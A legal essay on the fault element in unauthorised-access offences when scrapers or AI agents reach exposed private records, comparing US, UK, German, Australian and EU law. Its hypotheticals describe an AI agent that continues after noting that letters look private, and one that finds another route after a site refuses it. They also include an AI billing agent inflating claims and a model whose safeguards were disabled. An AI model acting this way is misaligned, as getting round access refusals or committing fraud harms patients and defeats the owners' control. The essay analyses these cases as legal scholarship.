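# Intent and recklessness in AI-caused unauthorised access: does a scraper that stumbles on private data commit an offence?

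## What must be proved before stumbling on private data is a crime?

Unauthorised access to computer data is a criminal offence in most countries. Legislatures wrote these computer-misuse laws mainly for hackers who guess a password or break through a defence to reach someone else's data. But a good deal of private data sits in exposed records, which are files that anyone with the right web address can open, although their holders did not mean to publish them. For example, a hospital might upload a file to the wrong place, or a company might leave a storage folder open.

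Scrapers are well suited to finding such records. A scraper is software that automatically requests many web pages or files and saves the responses. A crawler is a scraper that finds new addresses as it goes. An AI agent can do the same work with less direction. Its user gives it a goal, and it chooses the steps, including which addresses to request. The operator is the person or company that starts any of this software.

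Whether the operator has committed a crime depends on whether the access was unauthorised and on the operator's state of mind. Access may not count as unauthorised if no password or other access control (a technical check on who may open a record) protected the data. The prosecution must also prove a particular state of mind, which lawyers call the fault element, or mens rea.

### How a scraper comes upon an exposed record

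To open a web page, a program sends a request for an address to a server, the computer that holds the files. The server returns either the file or an error code, such as 403 for "forbidden" or 404 for "not found". If the holder has set no access control, the server returns a patient's letter the same way it returns a press release. Often only the contents of the letter show that it is private.

Scrapers usually reach private data by following links. A crawler opens a page, collects every address on it, requests those, and repeats, so one forgotten link on an old staff page is enough to lead it there. Many sites also number their documents in the address, so a scraper can go from document 10451 to 10452 and onward until it reaches files that no page links to.

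Cloud storage can expose private data in a different way. The customer who rents a storage folder sets it to private or public, and a public folder may return a full list of its contents to any visitor. Customer portals can also expose data through guest access. They often let visitors without an account read a few help articles, and an administrator who sets the guest permissions too widely lets the same visitors read customers' files.

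The route a scraper took to private data can be evidence of its operator's state of mind. Following a published link is ordinary web use. Someone who counts through document numbers has decided to request files that nobody offered, although people also collect public archives this way. The operator of an AI agent may never learn which route the software took.

### An offence has parts

Criminal lawyers divide an offence into parts before asking about the accused's state of mind. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute wrote for US states to adopt or adapt, divides offences into conduct, the circumstances around it, and sometimes a result. In a typical unauthorised-access offence, the conduct is getting a record from a computer, and the circumstance is that the person had no authorisation. Some versions add a result, such as damage to the system.

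Section 2.02 of the Code requires the prosecution to prove a state of mind for each material part of an offence, and the required state can differ from part to part. Child and Ormerod (2021) describe many English offences in the same way in *Smith, Hogan, and Ormerod's Essentials of Criminal Law*, with strict liability as an exception.

The Code has no legal force of its own, but its fault provisions have shaped American criminal law more than any other part of the Code, according to the law review article *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022). New Hampshire's statute, *General Requirements of Culpability*, follows their wording closely, and the US Supreme Court uses the Code's definitions when it interprets federal crimes.

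### The fault ladder

The states of mind range from intention, the highest, to no fault, the lowest. Proof of a higher state also satisfies a requirement for any lower one, so if recklessness is enough for an offence, a person who acted knowingly is guilty too.

Intention, which the Code calls purpose, means aiming to do an act or cause a result. In *Borden v. United States* (2021), Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a driver who steers at a neighbour he hates, wanting to hit him. English law defines intention slightly more broadly. Since murder appeals in 1986 and 1998, a jury may find intention where death or serious injury was virtually certain to follow and the defendant realised it, even if the defendant did not want that result.

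Under the Code that last state of mind is knowledge. A person knows a circumstance if they are aware that it exists, and knows a result if they are aware that it is practically certain. Kagan's example is a getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in the way, would prefer a clear road, and drives on. English courts interpret "knowledge" strictly. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2024), a guide for judges directing juries, gives the example of a buyer of stolen goods, who knows the goods are stolen only if sure of it. Thinking that they might be stolen is suspicion, which does not amount to knowledge.

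The doctrine of wilful blindness can stop people from escaping liability by choosing not to check what they suspect. If a man drives a stranger's suitcase across a border, suspects that it holds drugs and chooses not to look, an English jury may treat that as evidence that he knew. In a 1951 case that the Judiciary of England and Wales still cites, the judge saw "a vast distinction" between deliberately not asking and merely neglecting to ask what a prudent person would have asked. Only the first counts as knowledge. The Code reaches a similar result, but the prosecution need not show that anybody avoided finding out. Awareness of a high probability that a fact exists is enough, unless the person actually believes, however foolishly, that it does not.

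A person is reckless when they knowingly take a risk they should not take. For example, a driver is reckless if they speed past a school at closing time, aware that a child may step out. Under the Code, a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and doing so must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave.

The leading English authority is *R v G* (2003), a decision of the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court. The Law Gazette reported it in *Disclosure of information by prosecution*. Two boys, aged 11 and 12, set fire to newspapers behind a shop, threw them under a plastic dustbin, and left. The fire spread and did about £1 million of damage. Everyone at the trial accepted that neither boy had seen any risk of that. Following an earlier precedent, *R v Caldwell*, the judge told the jury to ask whether a reasonable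 man would have found the risk obvious, making no allowance for the boys' age, and the jury convicted. The Lords allowed the appeal and abandoned the *Caldwell* test. They held that failing to see a risk may be stupid or unimaginative, but should not make someone guilty of a serious crime.

Under the test in *R v G*, a person is reckless if they are aware of a risk that a circumstance exists or that a result will occur, and taking that risk is unreasonable given what they know. The part about circumstances is relevant here because lack of authorisation is a circumstance. *R v G* was an arson case, but the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness in Australia and other common law jurisdictions* notes that the test probably applies to every English offence of recklessness unless Parliament has provided otherwise.

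Definitions of recklessness differ on how big the risk must be. The English definition refers to "a risk", while the Code and Australian federal law require a substantial one. For offences against the person, courts in the Australian state of Victoria go further and require the defendant to have foreseen that harm was probable. An operator who foresees a small chance that a scraper will reach private files could therefore be reckless in some countries but not others.

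A defendant who says the risk never crossed his mind can still be convicted. In *Banditt v The Queen* (2005), judges of the High Court of Australia quoted Lord Bingham's remark in *R v G* that a jury need not accept such a claim when everything the defendant did and said points the other way. They also quoted an older observation that nobody can close his mind to a risk without first realising that it is there. Emails, warnings from colleagues and the software's settings are therefore important evidence of whether a scraper's operator recognised the risk.

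A person can be negligent without being aware of the risk. A driver who turns across a cycle lane without thinking about cyclists, and hits one, should have noticed the risk. Under the Code, the failure to notice must be a gross departure from reasonable care, which is much worse than an ordinary slip.

Strict liability is the lowest standard, under which the prosecution does not have to prove any state of mind for some or all parts of the offence. In many places, a driver with a broken speedometer who honestly believes the car is within the limit is still guilty of speeding. In New Hampshire, strict liability can apply only to "violations", a class of offence below misdemeanours.

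### Which word governs "without authorisation"

Under a hypothetical statute, anyone who intentionally opens a computer record without authorisation commits an offence. A woman clicks on a search result, and it opens a stranger's medical letter. Whether her access was unauthorised is open to dispute when nobody locked the file. But even if we assume it was, and she meant to click, must she also have intended her access to be unauthorised, or known or suspected that it was, to be guilty?

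If "intentionally" applies only to opening the letter, and no mental state is required for the other elements of the offence, she is guilty as soon as the letter appears. If she must have known that she lacked authorisation, she is not guilty unless she had learned this before she clicked. If recklessness is enough, she is guilty only if she had noticed a risk, perhaps from the title of the search result, and it was unreasonable to click anyway.

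Statutes often leave unclear which parts of an offence a fault word applies to, and legal systems fill the gap differently. Under the Code, a fault word that appears once without distinguishing among the parts applies to all of them, unless a contrary purpose plainly appears. The woman would then need to have been aware that she had no authorisation, or to have believed or hoped that she had none. If a statute has no fault word, the Code requires at least recklessness. Australian federal law by default requires intention for conduct and recklessness for a circumstance or a result. An Australian court that read "intentionally" as applying only to the opening would therefore require recklessness about the authorisation.

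Authorisation raises a further difficulty because it is partly a legal idea. An operator might sincerely believe that anything without a password is free to take. If that is a mistake about what the criminal law forbids, it is normally no excuse, and section 2.02 of the Code has a rule to that effect. If it is a mistake about whether permission existed, it may show that the operator lacked the required knowledge. The two kinds of mistake are hard to tell apart. English courts have allowed something close to the second argument in a smuggling case, where a genuine but mistaken belief that the goods were not prohibited could defeat the charge.

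The mental state a statute requires matters even more when software chooses the steps. In an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' commentary, lawyers imagined a hospital whose AI billing agent begins, unprompted, to inflate claims. They concluded that no human had "knowingly" or "willfully" committed fraud, and that the staff were at worst negligent, which is not enough under the fraud statute. That seems right on their facts, but it depends on the statute requiring knowledge and on nobody at the hospital having had any warning. If recklessness were enough, a single ignored warning might change the answer.

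### Launch, encounter, afterwards

The act and the fault must also coincide. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a practitioners' guide to criminal liability for generative AI, places the relevant state of mind "at the time of the act", and English judges tell juries that any required knowledge must have existed at the time of the alleged offence. This is awkward to apply to a scraper because a guilty state of mind might arise at three different moments.

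The first is launch, when the operator picks the targets, writes the instructions and starts the software. Nobody can yet know that a particular letter is private, but the operator might want private records or realise that some are likely to turn up. How likely they must be before a large crawl counts as reckless is partly a matter of arithmetic. As Just Security observes, a generative model may respond differently to the same input, so the operator of an AI agent can foresee less of its route than the writer of a fixed script could.

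A scraper sends its request before it receives the content, so someone who learns from a letter that it is private has already opened it. That knowledge is relevant only to letters opened afterwards. Opening forty letters can be forty separate acts, with a different state of mind behind the first and the fortieth. A prosecutor may prefer to treat the whole crawl as one act, and the Code's definition of conduct does allow for "a series of acts".

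Afterwards, the operator keeps, uses or deletes the data. Discovering the letters then cannot make an innocent opening criminal. It can matter only for an offence of keeping, using or passing on the data. Under the Code, possession counts as an act if the person was aware of having control of the thing for long enough to have been able to give it up.

English law has one well-known way round the timing problem. In 1980 James Miller, who was squatting in a house, accidentally set fire to his mattress. He woke, saw it smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson in 1982 because he had created the danger and did nothing once he knew of it. This reasoning may not extend to someone who merely fails to delete a file, because opening a record is over in an instant, whereas Miller's fire was still spreading while he did nothing.

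### The hospital-spending crawl

In a hypothetical case, a company tells an AI agent to compile public spending figures for hospitals. The agent requests 50,000 pages, and 40 of them turn out to be letters about patients, on a server with no login. The facts are the same in all four versions of this case, and only the law differs.

- **Version A.** Nobody notices the letters.
- **Version B.** The agent's log contains a line noting that the letters look private, and the agent carries on.
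- **Version C.** The site refuses the agent's requests, and the agent finds another route.
- **Version D.** Staff find the letters a month later and keep them.

In Version A, the only human state of mind to examine is the one at launch. In Version D, people know what they have, but they learn it a month after the agent opened the letters. Versions B and C are harder to place. The warning in one and the refusal in the other come during the crawl, when knowledge or recklessness could still coincide with the next request, but only the software receives them. Whether a log line that no employee has read can count as the company's knowledge depends on attribution, the rule by which one person's act or state of mind counts as another's.

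## Can opening a record that nobody locked be unauthorised access?

The company's state of mind matters only if opening the letters was unauthorised. In some countries, the offence requires a security measure between the person and the data. In others, access without permission from someone entitled to give it is enough. The 40 letters in the hospital-spending crawl were on a server with no login, so in countries that require a security measure, the company may not have committed the offence, whatever it knew.

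The Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty and the main international treaty on the subject, permits both approaches. Article 2 requires member countries to criminalise access to a computer system "without right", but each country may limit its offence to access gained by "infringing security measures".

### Laws that require a barrier

The European Union adopted that narrower version. Article 3 of Directive 2013/40, on attacks against information systems, requires member states to punish access without right when it is committed "by infringing a security measure", though they can exclude minor cases. The directive sets only a minimum, so member states may also punish access that infringes no security measure. Article 323-1 of the French penal code, for example, covers anyone who fraudulently enters a data-processing system, whether or not they infringe a security measure.

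Section 202a of Germany's Criminal Code does require a barrier. The data must be *besonders gesichert*, or specially secured, against unauthorised access, and the offender must overcome that security to reach it. A hospital that leaves a patient's letter on an open server has not secured it, even if the letter is very private and the hospital would have strongly objected to a stranger reading it.

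Australia's main federal offence of this kind, section 478.1 of the Criminal Code, concerns unauthorised access to "restricted data", meaning data held in a computer where access is "restricted by an access control system" associated with a function of that computer. Data can meet this definition however the accused reached it. Someone who reads the payroll on a colleague's unlocked screen has bypassed no security, but the payroll is still restricted data if the system normally requires a password. A German court would also have to ask what security that person had overcome.

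This could matter when a record is exposed because its lock is faulty rather than missing. Suppose a hospital portal has a login, but its guest permissions let any visitor read patients' files. An Australian prosecutor could argue that an access control system still governs the files. The defence would answer that the system doesn't restrict access if it lets everyone in. The defence seems to have the stronger argument if an ordinary click opens the file. Its argument is weaker if the fault lets in only people who send an unusual request.

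### Laws that ask only about permission

Under the United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990, access can be unauthorised even if no barrier protects the data. Section 17 makes access unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control access to the data and does not have "consent to access by him of the kind in question" from somebody who is. A password helps to prove that consent was missing, but the prosecution can prove it in other ways.

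Hardly any website owners give visitors express consent, so courts have to infer it. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager who had sent about five million emails to his former employer argued that a mail server exists to receive mail. The High Court accepted that a server's operator ordinarily consents to receiving emails, but held that this consent did not cover emails sent to disrupt the system. He was charged with unauthorised modification of a computer rather than unauthorised access, but the question of implied consent is much the same.

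On that reasoning, a hospital with a public website consents to strangers reading what it publishes there for them. A letter uploaded by mistake is a harder case. The prosecution would argue that the hospital never agreed to anyone reading it. The defence would argue that visitors can judge consent only by what is available on a site, and the letter was available like any other page. The wording of section 17 slightly favours the prosecution, because the test is whether the person has consent, not whether they appear to have it. An honest mistake about consent would then matter only to the visitor's state of mind.

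### The American gate

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtains information. The Act covers practically every computer on the internet. Congress did not define authorisation, and for decades courts disagreed about whether breaking an employer's rules or a website's terms made access unauthorised.

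The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in June 2021, by six votes to three according to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States* page. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had searched a police database for a licence plate in exchange for money. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose, and the Court held that he had not broken the Act. Under its "gates-up-or-down" test, a person either can or cannot enter a computer system, or a given part of it, and a bad motive does not make permitted entry unauthorised.

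The Court did not settle what counts as a gate. In footnote 9 it suggested that authorisation resembles authentication, meaning a check on the user's credentials. But in footnote 8 it declined to decide whether "limits contained in contracts or policies" can count as well as technical ones. In *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, the law professor Orin Kerr (2021) found footnote 8 puzzling, since the case seemed to be about whether a policy could make access unauthorised. His best guess was that the Court had left lower courts to work out which barriers count. EFF, a digital-rights group that campaigns for a narrow reading of the Act, thinks most of the opinion supports requiring a technical barrier, despite footnote 8. If EFF is right, an unlocked letter has no gate in front of it, but if a policy can be a gate, a notice reading "hospital staff only" might be one.

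The leading appeal decision on scraping since then is *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. A data company, hiQ, used bots to copy public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which staff might leave. LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter telling it to stop. LinkedIn's systems also blocked about 95 million automated scraping attempts a day.

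The judges sorted computers into three kinds: those open to the public, those that require permission the user has, and those that require permission the user lacks. They put public profiles in the first group, where access needs no permission. In their view, refusing one visitor access to something open to everyone else is a ban, not a lack of authorisation. They also relied on the Act's legislative history, in which members of Congress repeatedly compared the offence to breaking and entering.

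This reasoning may not protect someone who opens a patient's letter. The appeal concerned a temporary order, so the judges only had to find that hiQ had raised a serious question. And LinkedIn's members had chosen to make their profiles public, whereas nobody chose to publish the letters. The judges also noted that parts of a public website may require authorisation. But they described private information as information marked off with "a permission requirement of some sort", and a letter on an open server has none.

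The Ninth Circuit had earlier ruled against a scraper in *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), usually known as *Power Ventures*. Power Ventures ran a site that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks. In December 2008 it began promoting itself through the accounts of Facebook members who had agreed to this. Facebook sent a letter ordering it to stop, then blocked its IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. The company switched to other addresses and carried on.

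The judges held that Power lacked authorisation once it had received the letter, because Facebook had explicitly withdrawn any permission. They compared Facebook to a bank, which can ban a man who walks in carrying a shotgun even if a friend has given him the key to a safe deposit box and permission to open it.

Both companies in these cases ignored a letter telling them to stop, but the judges in *hiQ* distinguished the earlier case because Facebook's data was behind usernames and passwords. On their reasoning, a letter can make access unauthorised only if the data is already restricted in some such way. A hospital that told a crawler's operator to stop but left its server open could probably not rely on the CFAA in the Ninth Circuit.

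State law may be wider. California's computer-crime statute covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer and takes data "without permission". The Ninth Circuit noted that the access itself need not be unauthorised. This brings California closer to the British approach.

Federal judges outside the Ninth Circuit do not have to follow *hiQ*. In October 2022 a court in Delaware let some of the airline Ryanair's scraping claims against Booking Holdings proceed, and the law firm Proskauer thought the decision might revive the use of the CFAA against scrapers. Ryanair won before a jury in 2024, but the judge overturned the verdict in January 2025 because the airline had not proved the $5,000 loss that such a civil claim requires. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided the appeal in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, about an AI shopping agent, on the question of who had accessed Amazon's computers. ZwillGen's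 *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) reports that the court did not rule on authorisation.

### Who decides what is open on the web?

In the physical world, people mostly know where they may go. They may enter a shop through the front door during opening hours, but not through the back window. In *Norms of Computer Trespass*, Kerr (2016) argues that computer-misuse law must also rest on such shared norms. He says the norms for computers have not yet settled, because the technology changes too fast and lawyers write terms of use that contradict what the software allows. He therefore thinks judges should choose sensible norms, which people will eventually take for granted.

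Kerr would not leave the choice to juries, and a survey he cites suggests why. The legal scholar Matthew Kugler asked 593 American adults to rate, from one to six, how far people in various scenarios had been authorised to use a computer. Even the highest average, for an employee who checked the weather at work, was only 2.32. Yet 60% thought the employee deserved no punishment, and another 32% thought a penalty like a parking ticket would be enough. A jury told only that "unauthorised" means "without permission" might therefore convict people whom hardly anyone wants to punish.

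Kerr argues that the norm on the web is openness, because the technical documents that define it describe a server that responds to requests from anyone. He compares connecting a server to the web to taking a stall at a public fair, where the seller cannot complain that people look at the goods. In his view, only an authentication requirement, such as a password, closes off part of the web. He calls other restrictions "speed bumps" and argues that getting round them should not be a crime. Kerr had taken a side in these disputes, having represented Andrew Auernheimer, whom prosecutors charged after a program he helped design collected data from unpublished AT&T web addresses.

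James Grimmelmann (2016), in *Consenting to Computer Use*, objects that authorisation depends on what the owner allows, and that what the computer allows is only evidence of the owner's consent. He cites a nineteenth-century case in which a shopkeeper left a box of matches on the counter for customers to light their pipes. A man took the whole box, and the court upheld his conviction for larceny. Nothing had physically stopped him, but any reasonable customer would have understood that the offer did not cover the whole box. Grimmelmann would apply the same test to computers, considering how the owner set up the machine and what the owner said.

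For exposed records, the two theories are closer than they sound. Grimmelmann's test depends on what a reasonable user would understand, so an owner's unspoken wish to keep a page private does not count. Someone who follows a link on a hospital's website has good reason to think the hospital wants people to open the page. That belief is harder to justify for someone who is trying document numbers in sequence, or who has already opened thirty patient letters in a row, though Kerr's rule would treat the next letter the same as the first.

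Grimmelmann also separates what an owner in fact allows from what a court decides to treat as allowed, which is a question of policy. He thinks Kerr's arguments are about that policy question. A court could accept that an owner had forbidden something and still hold that ignoring the ban is too trivial to be a crime.

Sacharoff, another American law professor, doubts that trespass is a good model. He traces the Act's faults, such as arbitrary enforcement and the punishment of innocent behaviour, to criminal trespass law itself, and thinks Congress should probably abolish this part of the Act.

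Private records raise a further problem for the comparison with a fair. Kerr says that a website's owner takes the risk that people will find what is on it. That is reasonable when the owner is the one harmed, but a patient whose letter ends up on an open server also bears the risk, and had no say in how the hospital set up its computers. Although this may be a better reason to punish the hospital than the scraper, it weakens the claim that whoever is harmed had agreed to the terms of the open web.

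### Signs that fall short of a lock

An owner can signal that visitors are unwelcome without setting a password. Such signals usually don't matter under barrier laws unless one amounts to a security measure. Under permission laws, they can be evidence that the owner did not consent.

One sign that access is unauthorised is that the owner never published the record's address. Kerr sees no workable line between an easy address and one so hard to guess that opening it is implicitly forbidden, because computers find even complicated addresses easily. This is true of serial numbers but not of long random addresses. If an address ends in 32 random characters, all digits or letters from a to f, a computer making a billion guesses a second would need hundreds of billions of times the age of the universe to try every combination. Document-sharing services use such links as keys. A scraper that reaches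 one has almost certainly found the link somewhere rather than guessed it, so its operator looks more like someone who found a dropped key than someone who broke in.

A robots.txt file, which lists the pages a site does not want bots to visit, is a weaker sign. The Ninth Circuit described compliance as voluntary, and LinkedIn's public profiles remained public even though its file barred most bots. In Britain the file might be evidence that the owner did not consent to automated reading, though many sites use one only to keep pages out of search results.

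In *Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a site's terms of use does not by itself make access unauthorised. Few people read the terms, and Kerr points out that they can be arbitrary. A site could, for example, forbid visits by left-handed opera lovers. The preamble to the EU directive likewise advises against prosecutions based only on a breach of terms of service.

American judges have disagreed about IP blocks. In a 2013 case about copied Craigslist advertisements, Judge Charles Breyer called a block "a real barrier" and a clear signal that the owner had withdrawn permission. Kerr thinks he was wrong, because people change IP addresses whenever they move from home to work or restart a modem. In *Power Ventures*, the appeal judges said that bypassing a block is not by itself unauthorised access, because the user may never notice the block or may assume that a flatmate caused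 it.

Kerr found CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, harder to decide. He concluded that a bot that solves one is not trespassing, because the site shows every visitor the answer to type in.

Error messages are the most direct signal, because the server refuses a particular request. The best case on them is the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Healthcare Advocates, Inc. v. Harding, Earley, Follmer & Frailey* (2007). In July 2003 staff at the Harding law firm used the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public library of old web pages, to see earlier versions of the website of Healthcare Advocates, a company that was suing the firm's clients. Healthcare Advocates had just added a robots.txt file, and the Archive's policy was to hide the old pages of any site that did so. But two of the Archive's servers were malfunctioning, so some requests brought up the page, while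 others brought up a message that the site's owner had blocked it. One employee who got the message clicked a link in it to a list of available pages, and carried on opening and printing them.

Healthcare Advocates sued the firm for hacking, arguing that the staff had learned from the first refusal that they were not supposed to see any of the pages. Judge Robert Kelly ruled for the firm because its staff had used the website in the ordinary way and the servers had sent them the pages. He wrote of the malfunction that "getting lucky is not equivalent to exceeding authorized access".

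The judge said that a robots.txt file by itself is not like a password. But the Archive's software normally enforced the file, so on these facts it was an access control under a separate copyright statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The same file may be only a request on a site where no software enforces it.

The judge emphasised that the firm had done nothing to get past the block. The ruling is therefore more helpful to a scraper that moves on when a server refuses to send a page than to one that tries another way to get that page.

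### Versions A and C in each country

Version A, in which nobody notices the letters, is not unauthorised access under German law or Australia's section 478.1, because no security measure or access control system protected the letters. The same is true in any EU country that has adopted only the directive's minimum.

In the United Kingdom, the access may well be unauthorised, because the hospital never consented to strangers reading patients' letters. The defence would have to persuade the court that leaving the letters on a public server amounted to consent. A prosecution is also possible in France, because the law does not require the letters to have been behind a barrier, but the prosecutor would have to show that the access was fraudulent.

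Version A is probably not an offence under the US CFAA in the Ninth Circuit. Other federal courts may well agree, although footnote 8 of *Van Buren* leaves them free to treat a written policy as a limit on access. A prosecutor in California could try charging it under the state statute instead.

In version C, the site refuses the agent's requests and the agent finds another route. Whether that access is unauthorised depends largely on why the site refused. A server may turn a bot away for sending requests too fast, and would send the same page an hour later. The operator can infer little from that refusal about who may read the letters. A "forbidden" error on the letters themselves is much closer to an access control.

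If the refusal was of that kind, version C is unauthorised in the United Kingdom on almost any view, because the hospital's server had refused the request. It is probably unauthorised in Australia too, if the system that refused the request also controlled access to the letters. In Germany, the answer depends more on how the agent reached the letter. An agent that forges a login token has overcome the hospital's security, but one that finds a second copy in an open storage folder arguably has not, since nothing secured that copy.

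An American court would also consider how the agent reached the record. Using someone else's password would be unauthorised access even in the Ninth Circuit. If the agent only switched IP addresses to reach pages that anyone else could open, *hiQ* suggests that this would not be unauthorised access. A judge elsewhere who shares Breyer's view of IP blocks could decide the opposite.

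## What must the operator have intended or known under United States law?

Even if opening a record was unauthorised, an American operator is guilty only if they had the state of mind that the offence requires. The federal offence that best fits the hospital letters requires intent, so recklessness is not enough. The courts have not settled whether the operator need only have intended to open the page or must also have known that nobody had authorised it.

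### The fault requirements of the CFAA

The CFAA (18 U.S.C. § 1030) contains several offences with different fault requirements. Five of these offences could apply to a scraper.

| Provision | Conduct | Fault about the result | Longest prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and so obtaining information | None | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
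| (a)(4) | Knowingly doing either of these things and so obtaining something of value | Intent to defraud | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sending a program, code or command | Intentionally causing damage | 10 years if a listed harm follows, otherwise 1 (more for serious injury or death) |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation | Recklessly causing damage | 5 years if a listed harm follows, otherwise 1 |
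| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation | None, if damage and loss follow | 1 year |

The listed harms include losses of at least $5,000 in a year and interference with a patient's treatment.

Opening the letters fits (a)(2), which requires neither damage nor fraud. The maximum sentence rises to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, was furthering another crime or a civil wrong, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. Many scraping companies work for profit, so prosecutors could often seek the higher maximum.

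The word "recklessly" in (a)(5)(B) applies only to damage. The prosecution must also prove that the defendant intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. The Act defines damage as impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data or a system, so a loss of confidentiality alone does not count. Merely reading a hospital's letter does not trigger (a)(5)(B), however reckless the reader was, because the letter is still intact and the hospital can still open it.

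A crawl could also cause damage by sending so many requests that the hospital's server stops working. Recklessness about that danger would matter, but only if the operator had intentionally accessed the server without authorisation.

This limits a theory that the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest in *AI Gone Rogue*: a company might be liable under (a)(5)(B) if it disabled a model's safeguards, told it to exploit software flaws and left it connected to the internet. Those facts may well show recklessness about damage, but they do not by themselves show that the company intended the model to enter anybody else's computer.

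### Why Congress replaced "knowingly"

The original 1984 Act punished people who "knowingly" accessed a computer without authorisation. In 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally" in what is now (a)(2). The Senate Judiciary Committee's report *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986) explains why. The committee was worried about hackers, including a group of teenagers who had accessed the radiation-treatment records of 6,000 patients at a New York cancer hospital, but it also wanted to protect people who "stumble into" somebody else's files.

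The Committee was concerned that a person who is practically certain of a result is treated as knowing it, even if he does not want it. Someone might deliberately sign on to a shared terminal and then open the wrong file by mistake. A jury might find that he had been practically certain that signing on could lead to such a mistake, and convict him of knowing access. The new word would require the prosecution to show that entering another person's files without authorisation was his "conscious objective".

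The change helps the operator of a large crawl. A company that requests 50,000 pages from hospital websites might be practically certain that a few private records will turn up. A prosecutor could have argued under the 1984 wording that it therefore accessed them knowingly. Under the 1986 wording, as the Committee understood it, the prosecutor would have to show that the company was trying to reach such records.

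The change does not help an operator who launches a crawl hoping to find patients' letters. The Act also punishes attempts, so the operator could be guilty even if the crawl found no letters, provided the access they sought would have been unauthorised.

The Committee also expected people who gain access by mistake "to withdraw immediately". It thought prosecution was justified if they deliberately maintained access instead, since they could form the intention after getting in. A scraper makes a separate request for each page, whereas a user in 1986 might stay signed on to one machine for an hour. The nearest equivalent is therefore an operator who realises what the crawl has reached and lets it continue.

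Deleting the scraped data would not undo an intentional offence. The Justice Department had asked whether "obtaining information" required taking a copy away, and the Committee answered that merely looking at the data was enough.

The committee report is not part of the statute and was written for a much narrower offence. In 1986, (a)(2) covered financial records and credit files, but it now covers information of every kind. That seems a reason to take the Committee's concern more seriously, since far more people can now open a covered file by accident.

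### What Robert Morris had to intend

The leading case on the word "intentionally" is *United States v. Morris* (1991), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted to show how weak network security was. The worm got into computers by exploiting software flaws, using trusted connections between machines, and guessing passwords.

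Morris had tried to make the worm unobtrusive. It checked whether each computer already had a copy, and normally did not copy itself again if it found one. But he feared that programmers would defeat it by making their machines falsely report a copy, so he programmed it to copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check each machine. Computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres, and dealing with the worm cost between $200 and more than $53,000 at each site.

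The provision then in force punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused a loss of $1,000 or more. Morris argued that he had to have intended the loss as well as the access. The judges thought the grammar alone did not settle the question, but they disagreed with him because of how Congress had changed the law. The 1984 version had put "knowingly" before both the access and the harm, while the 1986 version put "intentionally" only before the access. Congress had said the change was meant to protect people who stumble into files, a reason that also concerned access. The court upheld Morris's conviction, for which he had received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

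Congress has since divided that provision into the three tiers of (a)(5). On the same facts today, a prosecutor could try to prove recklessness by showing that Morris built in the check because he knew multiple copies would slow a computer and eventually crash it, and then weakened the check.

*Morris* leaves open whether a defendant must know that he lacks authorisation. The court held that "intentionally" governs the "accesses" phrase, which in the statute includes the words "without authorization". But the judges did not have to decide whether Morris knew he lacked authorisation, and he could hardly have argued that he did not, because his program guessed strangers' passwords.

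Cohen and colleagues also cite *Morris* as guidance for AI cases, because the worm spread without further direction from its creator. The case does show that a person can intentionally access computers they never chose individually. But Morris designed his program to break into machines where he had no account, whereas an operator who asks an agent for hospital spending figures has given it no such purpose.

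### Must the operator know that the access was unauthorised?

The Supreme Court has not answered this question for the CFAA, but two of its decisions on other crimes favour defendants. One is *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), in which a foreign student lost his right to stay in the country after his university dismissed him for poor grades. He later fired guns at a shooting range. Federal law bars people who are in the country unlawfully from possessing guns, and the Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew both that he had a gun and that he was in the country unlawfully.

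Mistakes of law are normally no excuse, but under *Rehaif* a mistake about a "collateral" legal question, meaning one separate from the offence itself, can show that the defendant lacked the required knowledge. Rehaif's mistake would have been about immigration law, which is separate from the gun ban.

The second decision, *Ruan v. United States* (2022), is closer to computer access because it concerned the word "authorized". Two doctors had been prescribing controlled drugs, and the statute makes it a crime to distribute such drugs "knowingly or intentionally", "except as authorized". The Supreme Court held that "knowingly or intentionally" also applies to the lack of authorisation. Once a doctor produces evidence that a prescription was authorised, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the doctor knew or intended that it was unauthorised. Six justices joined the Court's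 opinion, according to Willamette Law Online's *Xiulu Ruan v. United States* (2022), and the other three agreed only with the result.

*Ruan* relied on a presumption that a word such as "knowingly" extends to the parts of an offence that "separate wrongful from innocent acts". Opening a web page is innocent, and only the lack of authorisation makes it a crime, so there is a strong case for applying the presumption to that element.

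A prosecutor could still argue for the narrower reading, under which a person who meant to open the page is guilty if they turn out to have lacked authorisation. In (a)(2), "intentionally" stands directly before "accesses", and Congress did not repeat it before "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access". A related offence, (a)(3), which protects non-public federal government computers, separates the two ideas more clearly, applying to a person who "intentionally, without authorization", accesses one. But the narrower reading would cover the people the Senate Committee wanted to leave out, most of whom would have had no warning.

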